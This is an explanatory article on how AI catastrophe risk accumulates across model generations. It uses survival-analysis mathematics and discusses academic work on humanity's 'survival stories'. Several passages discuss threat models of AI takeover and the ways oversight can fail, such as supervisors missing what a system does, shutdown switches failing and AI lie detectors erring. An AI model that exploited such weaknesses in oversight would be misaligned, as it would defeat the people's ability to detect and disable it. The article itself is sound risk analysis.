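# Cumulative AI catastrophe risk across model generations and deployments

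## What is the argument that AI risk adds up over time?

Cumulative AI catastrophe risk is the total chance that AI causes an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control, across a series of models and all the time people spend running them. Public debate instead mostly focuses on a single figure that researchers and executives call p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes such a disaster. Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that no scientific method can determine this probability.

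Companies build AI models repeatedly, which a single risk figure does not show. A developer trains a model, runs it inside the company, sells access to it, and by then is already training a stronger one. If each round carries even a small chance of disaster, the chance over many rounds is larger, and possibly much larger, than in any one round.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, compares repeatedly accepting a risk of extinction to playing Russian roulette a hundred times in a row for a million dollars a round. The player will almost certainly die, and raising the prize to a billion doesn't change that. Similarly, a society that accepts a risk of extinction whenever the benefits look good enough will keep finding reasons to take the risk until it goes extinct.

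### The premises

A *generation* here means a new frontier model, or a family of models a developer releases together, that is more capable than its predecessors. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each generation carries some chance of catastrophe.
2. New generations keep coming.
3. The chance does not shrink fast enough from one generation to the next.
4. So catastrophe becomes likely over enough generations, and in the end nearly certain.

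None of this requires any particular model to be very dangerous. Someone can be 99 percent confident in every release and still expect disaster.

### Hazard and survival probability

Two terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail, make the argument exact. The *hazard* is the chance of catastrophe in the next period or generation, given that none has happened so far. The *survival probability* is the chance that no catastrophe happens over a stated span. To find it, multiply the chances of getting through each step. With hazards h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ, the survival probability is

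(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

Suppose the hazard stays at 1 percent per release. The chance of getting through one release without a catastrophe is 0.99, and the chance of getting through 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 39 percent over 50 releases and about 50 percent over 69 releases.

The same curve describes radioactive decay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies it to a much milder failure, AI agents breaking down partway through long tasks. If the hazard is constant, the chance of survival declines exponentially with a fixed half-life, and it falls to 80 percent in about a third of the time it takes to fall to 50 percent. In the example of 1 percent risk per release, it falls to 80 percent after 22 releases and to 50 percent after 69.

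When risk is continuous, adding hazards is easier than multiplying survival probabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, uses a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

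The total risk depends heavily on the condition "given that none has happened so far". Suppose that every release relies on the same training method, and that there is a 1 percent chance that the method has a fatal flaw that would cause a catastrophe at the first release. The first release then carries a hazard of 1 percent. If it goes well, the method is sound and later releases carry no hazard, so sixty-nine releases carry a total risk of 1 percent instead of 50. The multiplication is still correct, but premise 3 is false because the hazard fell after the first release. The total climbs to 50 percent only if each release can fail for reasons of its own, so that past success is no guarantee. The probability of survival approaches zero only if the sum of the hazards grows without limit.

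### What counts as one exposure

The example treats a release as one *exposure*, or one occasion on which the world runs the risk. Other units are just as natural, because a model could start to act against its developers during a training run, before any customer has seen it, or after many uneventful months of *deployment*, the period in which people use a model, inside or outside a company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of leading companies' safety rules by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the companies typically plan tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, which suggests they do not think the danger is limited to one stage.

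The choice of unit can swamp everything else. Take three companies that each release two generations a year, and follow them for ten years at "1 percent":

| One exposure is | Exposures in ten years | Chance of catastrophe at 1 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| a calendar year | 10 | 10 percent |
| a release | 60 | 45 percent |
| a month of operation, all companies together | 120 | 70 percent |
| a month of operation at one company | 360 | 97 percent |

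Different risk figures can be consistent with each other. A total of 45 percent works out at 1 percent per release, 0.5 percent per month, or 0.17 percent per company per month, all describing the same world. A small percentage can mislead when someone quotes it without its unit or applies an intuition about one unit to another. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from a forecasting group, gives as an example a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. With three companies, that limit allows a total risk of about 42 percent over a year and a half (54 company-months at 1 percent each), so it is less strict than it sounds. The group states that it derived the monthly figure from a total of around 40 percent.

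Choosing a unit for risk also means making an assumption about where the danger comes from. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023), which collects benchmarks for the likelihood of AI disaster, treats some risks as yearly chances and others as the chance attached to a one-time event. Gan uses a related distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State risk* grows with the time spent in a situation, such as running models of a given capability. *Step risk* comes from moving to a new situation, such as building a stronger model, and in Gan's model it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

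On that accounting, the number of releases does not matter. A developer that divides one large advance into ten small releases runs the same step risk as one that makes the advance in a single release. So "1 percent per release" is at best an easily counted proxy for something else, and the number of releases is a poor guide to the total risk.

### The fullest academic statement

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, make the most developed case that the risk accumulates, though they fold it into a larger argument. The three philosophers begin with two claims: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then look for ways in which humanity might survive, and settle on four:

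- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems arrive, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

They estimate the danger by multiplying the chances that each protection fails, given that the ones before it have failed. A reader who gives each protection a 50 percent chance of holding gets a 6.25 percent chance of destruction, while one who gives each a 10 percent chance gets about 66 percent.

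That multiplication does not include model generations. Repeated risk enters mainly through oversight, which would have to keep working for "a few thousand years", the span the authors set for the whole analysis. Their definition of failing to survive is also narrower than the definition of catastrophe used above. It covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI systems hold political control while people still run their own private lives.

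Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, use the term *bottlenecking* for the fact that most safety methods depend on some fallible point. They argue that there is a "realistic hard cap" on how reliable such points can become. Each one lets some risk through, because a human supervisor can miss what a system is doing, a shutdown switch can fail, programmers make mistakes in the code that monitors AI, and a lie detector for AI models can give the wrong answer.

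The *perfection barrier* concerns how low the risk would have to be. Small risks that are not perfectly correlated add up to a large one over thousands of years. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year gives about a 95 percent chance over 3,000 years. To hold the total to 10 percent over the same period, the yearly risk would have to average about one in 28,000. Meanwhile, AI systems grow more capable, and Cappelen and colleagues expect that old safety techniques may not work on the newer systems, so that each advance brings new risks.

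In the earlier paper, "perfection barrier" means something different. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare safety to darts. Hitting the innermost tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas doing damage takes no aim. Their claim is about how hard each further reduction in risk is, while the later version is about how much reduction is needed over a long future, so a critic could accept either claim and reject the other.

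Bottlenecking by itself shows only that the hazard stays above zero. A fallible safeguard can become less fallible every year, and if the hazard falls quickly enough, the total risk can stay small even over an endless future. To conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, one also needs either the hard cap or some other reason why improvement would stall.

Cappelen and colleagues recognize the gap and grant that AI itself might help make AI safer. They reply, in an argument they call equilibrium fluctuation, that safety and danger will not advance in step. Now and then a new capability will outpace the existing safeguards, and enough such episodes will bring destruction even if the years between them are almost free of risk. They also offer a reason to think that new generations will keep coming. As long as systems remain safe, developers have every incentive to make them more powerful,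 and to give up a little control for a large gain in power.

In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that if the danger builds gradually, a rule against taking serious risks may never apply, because no single year of AI development is obviously the one to forbid. In their replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that this is true politically. They add that each year of development also makes later development more likely, because society comes to depend on AI, and that an ideal decision-maker would count this indirect effect as part of the year's risk.

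### The next decades and the whole future

A few thousand years is one of several possible spans, and it is important to use one consistently. AI Futures Project considers a far shorter span. Its worked example puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent over a year and a half of full-speed development, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is an average hazard rate of nearly 8 percent a month. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) fits an economic model to the same 75 percent and counts hazard only within this period. This assumes that the danger then ends, for example because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors.

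At the other extreme, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, want the risk counted for every decade of a future that could last billions of years. They rightly call this a much higher bar than safety for a decade or two. (Yampolskiy has elsewhere compared permanently safe superintelligence with a perpetual motion machine.)

Neither claim implies the other. Suppose the hazard is enormous for eighteen months and then vanishes, leaving humanity a 25 percent chance of a long future. None of that danger comes from repetition over centuries. Now suppose the hazard is one in a thousand per year forever. The risk over the next decade is only 1 percent, yet catastrophe is certain in the long run. Estimating the risk over the next ten years requires knowing how large the hazard is now. The claim about the whole future depends on how the hazard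 behaves in centuries for which nobody has data.

### Where the premises are open to dispute

Critics can deny that each generation carries a meaningful chance of catastrophe. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Grossi (2025) also questions the probability estimates in *What are the odds?*, distinguishing risk from uncertainty and stressing the limits of "linear" models that estimate danger one layer at a time.

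A technical plateau or a lasting ban could also stop new generations of AI from being developed, and Cappelen and colleagues list both among the ways humanity could survive. In their replies, they concede to another critic, Leonard Dung, that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in some way they left out. One possibility is that aligned AI systems hold misaligned ones in check.

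Most of the disagreement, though, is about whether the hazard falls fast enough. It could fall because developers learn from each generation, or because the generations share their main causes of failure, so surviving a few is strong evidence about the rest. It could also fall all at once. A reply beneath *On extinction risk over time and AI* objects that success with advanced AI "is not just another draw out of the extinction urn", since it promises a stable condition in which the draws stop. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly treats the first superintelligence as a single event after which total risk probably stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent all later ones.

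## When does a small repeated risk become a certainty?

Let pₙ be the hazard of generation n, and suppose every pₙ is below one. The hazard falls "fast enough" for humanity to have some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. If the sum is infinite, that chance is zero.

### Deriving the condition

The survival probability is a product with one factor for each generation, and two inequalities turn this product into a statement about a sum.

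For any hazard p, the number 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p). At p = 0.05 the two are 0.95 and 0.9512. Replacing every factor with its slightly larger exponential gives

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) ≤ e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)).

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and so does the survival probability, which makes catastrophe certain.

The other inequality gives a minimum for the survival probability. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the survival probability is at least 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ). This minimum is uninformative when the sum exceeds one. But if the infinite sum is finite, then after some generation the remaining hazards add up to less than one half, and the chance of surviving all later generations is at least one half. Only finitely many generations come before that point,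 and no hazard equals one, so the chance of surviving all of them is above zero. The chance of surviving every generation is at least half of that, so it is also above zero.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applies this condition to an AI system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum, which Scrivens calls "bounded cumulative risk". Accepting one unsafe change is a milder event than a catastrophe. Scrivens also describes such a system as "almost surely safe", which overstates the result, because in probability theory "almost surely" means with probability one. A finite sum ensures with probability one only that the number of unsafe changes accepted is finite, and even one of them could be irreversible.

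### The continuous version

Risk can also accumulate continuously. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model the danger from human technology in general, including AI. They define a catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The cumulative hazard H is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time, from now to the infinite future. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−H), which is above zero exactly when H is finite. Medical statisticians use the same formula for patients' survival, as Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) explain in *Survival prediction models*.

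Multiplying survival probabilities across generations is the discrete version of this formula. A generation with hazard p multiplies the survival probability by 1 − p, which adds −ln(1 − p) to the cumulative hazard. A 5 percent hazard adds 0.0513, so summing the percentages is a good approximation when hazards are small. The approximation is worse for large hazards, since a 50 percent hazard adds 0.69 rather than 0.50. Cumulative hazard is not a probability and can exceed one. A value of 0.105 leaves a 90 percent chance of survival, 0.69 leaves 50 percent, and 4.6 leaves 1 percent.

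Surviving AI "forever" means only that AI never causes the catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's survival probability is similarly limited, because it leaves out natural disasters. Citing earlier research, they put the risk of extinction from these below one in 870,000 a year. If that risk never falls, it will eventually end humanity whatever happens with technology, so their survival probability is the chance that humanity lasts until a natural disaster ends it.

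### Three series

Suppose the first generation carries a hazard of 5 percent, and consider three ways the later hazards might go.

**Constant hazard.** If every generation carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the sum of the risks over endless generations is infinite. The probability of surviving n generations is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below one half at the fourteenth generation and below 1 percent at the ninetieth. *Survival Strategies* (2008) makes the same point about yearly risk: the chance of surviving forever is exactly zero unless the chance of surviving each year is exactly one.

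Suppose the hazards decline geometrically, from 5 percent to 4 percent to 3.2 percent and so on, each 0.8 times the last. Their sum is 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25. By the two inequalities, the chance of surviving forever is between 75 percent (1 − 0.25) and 77.9 percent (e^(−0.25)). The exact figure is 77.6 percent. The first ten generations account for almost nine tenths of the sum.

**Harmonic decline.** The hazard in generation n is 5 percent divided by n, which gives 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.67 percent, 1.25 percent and so on. The hazards fall towards zero, at first faster than in the geometric case, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite. The terms 1/3 + 1/4 add up to more than one half, and so do the next four terms and the eight after that. Each doubling of the number of generations therefore adds at least 2.5 percentage points of hazard, so the total grows without limit. Catastrophe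 is certain, though it can take an extraordinarily long time.

| Survival after | Constant | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 generations | 60 percent | 80 percent | 86 percent |
| 100 generations | 0.6 percent | 78 percent | 77 percent |
| 1,000 generations | practically zero | 78 percent | 69 percent |
| 1,000,000 generations | practically zero | 78 percent | 49 percent |
| all generations | zero | 78 percent | zero |

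From the second generation to the eighty-fifth, a society on the harmonic path is more likely to have survived than one on the geometric path. After a hundred generations, their chances of survival are within a percentage point of each other, yet only the harmonic path makes eventual catastrophe certain. No track record can show which path a society is on, because whether the hazards have a finite sum depends entirely on those still to come. Changing the first hundred hazards, or the first million, changes the sum by only a finite amount.

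### How fast is fast enough?

*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) considers a risk that falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where t is time. If α is greater than 1, the total risk is finite and there is a chance of surviving indefinitely. At α = 1, the harmonic case, the total is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. Some sequences fall between these cases. Scrivens mentions hazards proportional to 1/(n × (ln n)²), which fall only a little faster than 1/n but still have a finite sum. There is no slowest rate of decline that leaves a chance of survival, because for any sequence of hazards that leaves one, we can construct another that falls more slowly and also leaves one.

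Having *some* chance is a very low bar, however. In a geometric decline, the sum is the first hazard divided by one minus the ratio between successive hazards. Starting from 5 percent, the chance of surviving forever is:

- 90 percent if each hazard is half the last;
- 36 percent if each is 0.95 times the last;
- 0.6 percent if each is 0.99 times the last.

All of these pass the test, including the one in which humanity almost certainly perishes.

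In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology makes the hazard grow as (1 + t)ᵏ while safety measures divide it by (1 + t)², so the hazard rate at time t is (1 + t)^(k−2). Whether catastrophe becomes certain depends on k. If k is below 1, the cumulative hazard is 1 / (1 − k). At k = 0.5 it is 2, which leaves a 13.5 percent chance of survival. At k = 0.9 it is 10, and the chance of survival is about one in 22,000. At k = 1.5 the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but the cumulative hazard is infinite and there is no chance of survival.

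### Must the risk reach zero?

People often sum up the argument by saying the risk must reach zero. The philosopher William MacAskill spoke in 2018 of reducing extinction risks "down basically to zero". Yampolskiy suggests much the same with his comparison to a perpetual motion machine in Info-Tech's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*.

Taken literally, the slogan is wrong. In the geometric series, every generation carries some risk, yet humanity has a 78 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. *What is existential security?* (Aird, 2020) quotes a similar example from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. If existential risk is 1 percent this century and falls by a tenth every century after that, the chance of surviving every century is about 90.46 percent. The slogan is partly right, because the sum can be finite only if the hazard eventually drops below any given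 positive level and stays there. A world whose hazard settles at a fixed positive level, for example because technology stops advancing, does not meet this condition.

A risk that keeps falling can still make catastrophe certain eventually. This happens if the risk falls like the terms of the harmonic series, or if it starts at 5 percent and creeps down towards 0.1 percent without ever going lower. A hard cap on the reliability of safeguards would have the same effect if it kept the risk above some fixed level, however small. The condition for safety is sometimes stated more loosely. In Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), an interview with Ord, the host Spencer Greenberg says that the yearly chances must be either really low or declining, and Ord agrees. Aird likewise describes a safe future as one where the risk trends downwards indefinitely or is extremely low and roughly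 stable.

Sandberg and Armstrong's paper on backup copies offers a good test case. Suppose each copy of something valuable has an independent 5 percent chance of being destroyed each year, and the owner replaces any lost copy from a surviving one. If the owner starts with one copy and adds another each year, the yearly chance of losing everything falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent to 0.0125 percent, and keeps falling. The chance that some copy survives forever is about 95 percent. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that far slower copying also works, since the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time. But they expect the main danger in practice to be "common-mode risks", which hit every copy at once. If such a risk holds steady at even one in a billion a year, no number of copies can prevent eventual loss.

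Aird points out that occasional rises in the hazard do no harm as long as the overall trend is downward, but this is true only if the rises become smaller or stop. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent at generations 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and zero at all others. The average hazard per generation falls towards zero, but catastrophe is still certain because there are infinitely many generations with a 5 percent hazard. The equilibrium fluctuation argument of Cappelen and colleagues relies on similar episodes, and it proves certain catastrophe only if they never end and their hazards do not shrink too quickly. Even then, catastrophe may take a very long time. In this example, the chance of getting through a million generations is still 74 percent.

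### "Ever" and "within a century"

The condition is not useful over a finite span, because a finite number of hazards always has a finite sum. Only the size of that sum matters then.

*Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns a model of extinction risk by the research group Rethink Priorities in which the long-run risk is one in 10,000 per year. One commenter objects that this leaves a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving a million years, and so amounts to assuming that no advanced civilization can last. Someone replies that it also gives a 99 percent chance of surviving any given century. Both are right, because the total risk grows with the time span. At this rate, it is about 9.5 percent over a thousand years and 63 percent over ten thousand.

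So a constant hazard can be tolerable if it is small enough for the period in question. In Aird's example, an annual risk of one in 100 trillion adds up to about 1 percent over the next trillion years. The longer the period, the smaller the hazard has to be. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers a billion years, or ten million centuries. With a constant risk r per century, the total risk is 1 − (1 − r)^10,000,000. To keep that below 10 percent, r could be no more than about one in 95 million.

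The same options can rank in opposite orders over the two time frames. Suppose the hazard in one world starts at 50 percent and halves with each generation, while in another it stays at 0.1 percent. The halving hazards have a finite sum and leave a 29 percent chance of surviving forever, whereas the constant hazard leaves no chance. But over the first hundred generations, the survival probability is 29 percent in the first world and 90 percent in the second, and the second stays ahead for more than 1,200 generations. Someone concerned with the coming century would be foolish to prefer the first world because its hazards have a finite sum.

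### Why the hazards need not be independent

Survival probabilities can be multiplied across generations even though the generations share training methods, developers and safeguards, because the product rule does not require independence. The chance of getting through two generations is the chance of getting through the first times the chance of getting through the second *given* that the first went well. Each further generation adds another such factor. Because each generation's hazard is conditional on having survived the earlier ones, it already reflects any dependence between them. Pratschke, Haase and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis*, use the rule to study deaths from colon cancer and note that conditioning on each period in turn always allows this factorization.

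Suppose that two models each individually have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The second model's hazard is its chance of causing one given that the first did not. If both would fail in exactly the same circumstances, for example because they share a flawed training method, that hazard is zero and the total risk is 5 percent. If their failures are independent, the hazard is 5 percent and the total is 9.75 percent. If they would never fail in the same circumstances, the hazard is 5/95, or about 5.3 percent, and the total is 10 percent. The product rule always gives the correct total if it uses this conditional hazard.

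Using unconditional probabilities as if they were hazards can make the danger look too small. With a constant hazard of 5 percent, the unconditional chance that the catastrophe comes in the second generation is 4.75 percent, because the world must first survive the first. For the third generation it is 4.51 percent, and each later figure is a twentieth smaller than the one before. The figures add up to one because the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually and can happen only once. Anyone who mistook them for hazards would see a finite sum and conclude that humanity has a 36 percent chance of surviving forever, when the true chance is zero.

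People can also overstate cumulative risk when they compound the average of an unknown hazard. In an example from the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, the risk per century is constant but unknown, and every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The average is 50 percent, and compounding it over ten centuries gives a survival probability of one in 1,024. But surviving a century is evidence that the risk is low, so the estimated hazard falls from 1/2 in the first century to 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The correct survival probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11, or one in 11.

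## How does uncertainty about alignment difficulty change the total?

Nobody knows how hard *alignment* is, meaning making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The difficulty is probably shared by many generations, since developers build each model with much the same methods as the last. Whether those methods are sound or have a deep weakness therefore affects whether all the generations are fairly safe or all are dangerous. This correlation makes the total risk lower than the result of compounding an average hazard across generations.

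### Why compounding the average overstates the risk

Suppose the hazard p is the same in every generation but unknown. For any given p, the chance of surviving n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The overall chance of survival is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the possible values of p, weighted by their probabilities. Compounding the average hazard m gives (1 − m)ⁿ instead. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about curves that bend upwards, (1 − m)ⁿ is never larger than the overall chance of survival.

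The proof is short. Plotted against p, the curve (1 − p)ⁿ never dips below the straight line that touches it at p = m:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ (1 − m)ⁿ − n(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹(p − m).

Now average both sides over p. Since m is the average of p, the average of p − m is zero and the last term disappears, which leaves

average of (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ (1 − m)ⁿ.

For a single generation, the two sides are equal, so uncertainty doesn't change the risk of the next release. For two or more generations, the left side is larger unless p is known exactly.

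There is also a ceiling. Nobody survives 50 generations without surviving the first, so the chance of survival can't exceed 1 − m. An average hazard of 5 percent is therefore compatible with a survival probability anywhere from 8 to 95 percent over 50 generations:

| Beliefs about the hazard, averaging 5 percent | Survival over 50 generations |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 5 percent | 8 percent |
| It is anything from 0 to 10 percent, all equally likely | 20 percent |
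| It is either 0.1 or 9.9 percent, equally likely | 48 percent |
| It is either 100 percent (a 5 percent chance) or zero | 95 percent |

Someone who reports only an average hazard has left out most of what determines the total.

### Easy or hard

In the third row of the table, alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard of 0.1 percent per generation, or hard, with a hazard of 9.9 percent. The chance of surviving 50 generations is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1 percent, if alignment is easy, and 0.901⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent, if it is hard. The overall chance of survival is the average of the two, about 48 percent.

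Each safe generation is also evidence about which world this is. Fifty safe generations are about 175 times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard, so by Bayes' rule they raise the probability of "easy" from 50 percent to about 99 percent. The estimated hazard of the next generation drops along the way:

| Safe generations so far | Chance that alignment is easy | Hazard of the next generation | Chance of getting this far | The same at a known 5 percent |
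|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 5 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 | 74 percent | 2.7 percent | 67 percent | 60 percent |
| 20 | 89 percent | 1.2 percent | 55 percent | 36 percent |
| 50 | 99.4 percent | 0.16 percent | 48 percent | 8 percent |
| 100 | over 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent | 45 percent | 0.6 percent |

In this example, developers learn nothing that makes their models safer. The true hazard never moves, and only the estimate falls.

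This result depends on all 50 generations sharing the same difficulty. If each generation were independently as likely to be easy to align as hard, the probability of survival would be back at 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 percent. If the field switched to a new kind of system every ten generations, and difficulty were redrawn only at each switch, it would be about 14 percent. The averaging argument is therefore more reassuring the more future systems have in common with present ones.

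A 48 percent chance of survival is also not reassuring. About 95 percent of the remaining risk comes from the hard world, where the chance of survival falls below one half by the seventh generation. If a reliable test could reveal the difficulty before the first release, and developers stopped if it showed that alignment was hard, survival over the whole span would rise from 48 to 98 percent. A track record can also distinguish the two worlds, but developers would have to risk catastrophe to build one.

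The same arithmetic applies to extinction from all causes. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to David Thorstad's criticisms of longtermism, starts from the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent per year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high. Suppose Stern's rate and a rate one tenth as large are equally credible. Compounding the average of the two rates gives a 0.4 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but averaging the two survival probabilities gives 18 percent, nearly all of it from the lower rate.

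The essay also quotes the economist Talbot Page, who wrote of catastrophic hypotheses of this kind that "there is only one 'trial.'" For example, whether superintelligent AI is possible doesn't change from year to year.

### The uniform prior and the Lindy effect

Two possible values for the hazard may seem artificially few. Under what statisticians call a uniform prior, as in the earlier ten-century example, every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The chance of surviving n generations is then the area under (1 − p)ⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of surviving m more generations after n safe ones is the chance of surviving all n + m divided by the chance of surviving the first n:

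(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With m = 1, the formula gives Laplace's rule of succession, in which the hazard of the next generation after n safe ones is 1/(n + 2). After 50 safe generations, the hazard is 1 in 52, or 1.9 percent. The chance of surviving another 50 is 51/101, or just over one half, and the chance of surviving another thousand is about 5 percent.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, connects this to a broader pattern in which some things tend to last longer the longer they have already lasted. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord shows that an unknown hazard rate is enough to produce this pattern, without the common explanation that old things have become more robust. If the hazard rate is constant and equally likely to be anything between 0 and some maximum K, the chance of lasting until time t is (1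 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt). For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), and the estimated hazard rate is close to 1/t. Ord's example is a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life. An observer who sees a particle survive becomes more confident that its half-life is long, even though the isotope gets no sturdier, so Ord describes its robustness as rising evidentially and not causally.

For AI, this means that a risk estimate could fall because developers are getting better at safety, or because the alignment problem happened to be easy, even if they learned nothing.

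How much reassurance a safe record provides depends heavily on the starting assumptions. After 50 safe generations, the estimated hazard is 0.16 percent on the easy-or-hard prior and 1.9 percent on the uniform one, a twelvefold difference. The uniform prior starts from an average hazard of 50 percent, which few people would accept for a first frontier model, and it puts very little weight on hazards near zero. Engineers who assess safety-critical software sometimes avoid relying on a single prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of priors and calculate the lowest chance of future failure-free operation under any of them.

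### What averaging cannot do

Uncertainty about the hazard helps much less over an endless future. In possible worlds where the hazards sum to infinity, the chance of surviving forever is zero. The overall chance is therefore the probability that the sum is finite, multiplied by the average chance of survival in the worlds where it is, so it cannot exceed the probability that the sum is finite.

In the easy-or-hard example, even the easy world has a constant hazard, so the sum of its hazards over endless generations is infinite. Survival falls from 45 percent after a hundred generations to 18 percent after a thousand and about one in 44,000 after ten thousand. More generally, Ord writes that if the hazard is certain to exceed some positive floor, the Lindy effect eventually fades and survival declines exponentially. A hard cap on the reliability of safeguards would create such a floor. The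 uniform prior has no floor, but it gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero, so survival still approaches zero, though much more slowly.

Suppose the hazard is equally likely to stay at 5 percent per generation or to start there and shrink by a fifth each generation. The chance of surviving forever is zero in the first case and 78 percent in the second, for an average of 39 percent. Anyone still around after a hundred generations could be 99 percent confident of surviving forever, because a constant hazard would almost certainly have ended in catastrophe by then. But 39 percent is still the relevant number for someone deciding whether to begin.

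Over the very long run, the total therefore depends mainly on how likely a lasting safe state is. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives five or ten percent as a reasonable probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. This figure is a personal judgment, and no record of past safety would allow a much better estimate.

### Were the early models ever dangerous?

Updating on a safe record assumes that each generation could have caused a catastrophe. A model that cannot plan over long periods or act without help would be harmless whether alignment is easy or hard, so its safety is not evidence either way. Suppose that 40 of the 50 safe generations were too weak to do irreversible damage. Then only ten count as evidence, and the probability that alignment is easy is 74 percent instead of 99. If all 50 were too weak, the probability is still 50 percent. This objection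 is serious because nobody knows exactly which capabilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and so nobody can say how many of the safe generations to count.

Engineers face a similar problem when they update a self-driving car's software or move the car to a new environment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews ways to argue from safe operation before a change to safety after it, including one that must assume the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a safety record from an old setting adds to confidence in a new one. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting and none in the old, confidence in the car's safety is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to only about 89.9 percent,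 and more driving there does not raise it further. This limit depends on the assessors' initial assumptions.

In that example, the new setting is milder than the old one, with adverse conditions in 9 percent of scenarios instead of 14 percent. AI developers are moving in the opposite direction, towards models that can do more damage and that people trust with more, so evidence from older models should carry over less well than it does there.

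Many tests of a single model can provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a long failure-free record can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence if the assessor suspects that the tests are correlated, because a long run of successes is also what one would expect from tests that keep repeating each other. The problem goes away if the assessor thinks the system might have no faults at all. In the paper's example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, the assessor starts out 70 percent confident that the system is fault-free, and further successes no longer undermine confidence. That much starting confidence is plausible for a simple protection system, but it seems much harder to justify for a frontier AI model.

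### Would anyone be here to see a failure?

Anyone who examines the history of AI will find no extinction in it, however dangerous the models were, because an extinction would have left nobody to examine it. Some people conclude that survival so far is no evidence of safety, and they make the same argument about the decades without a nuclear war.

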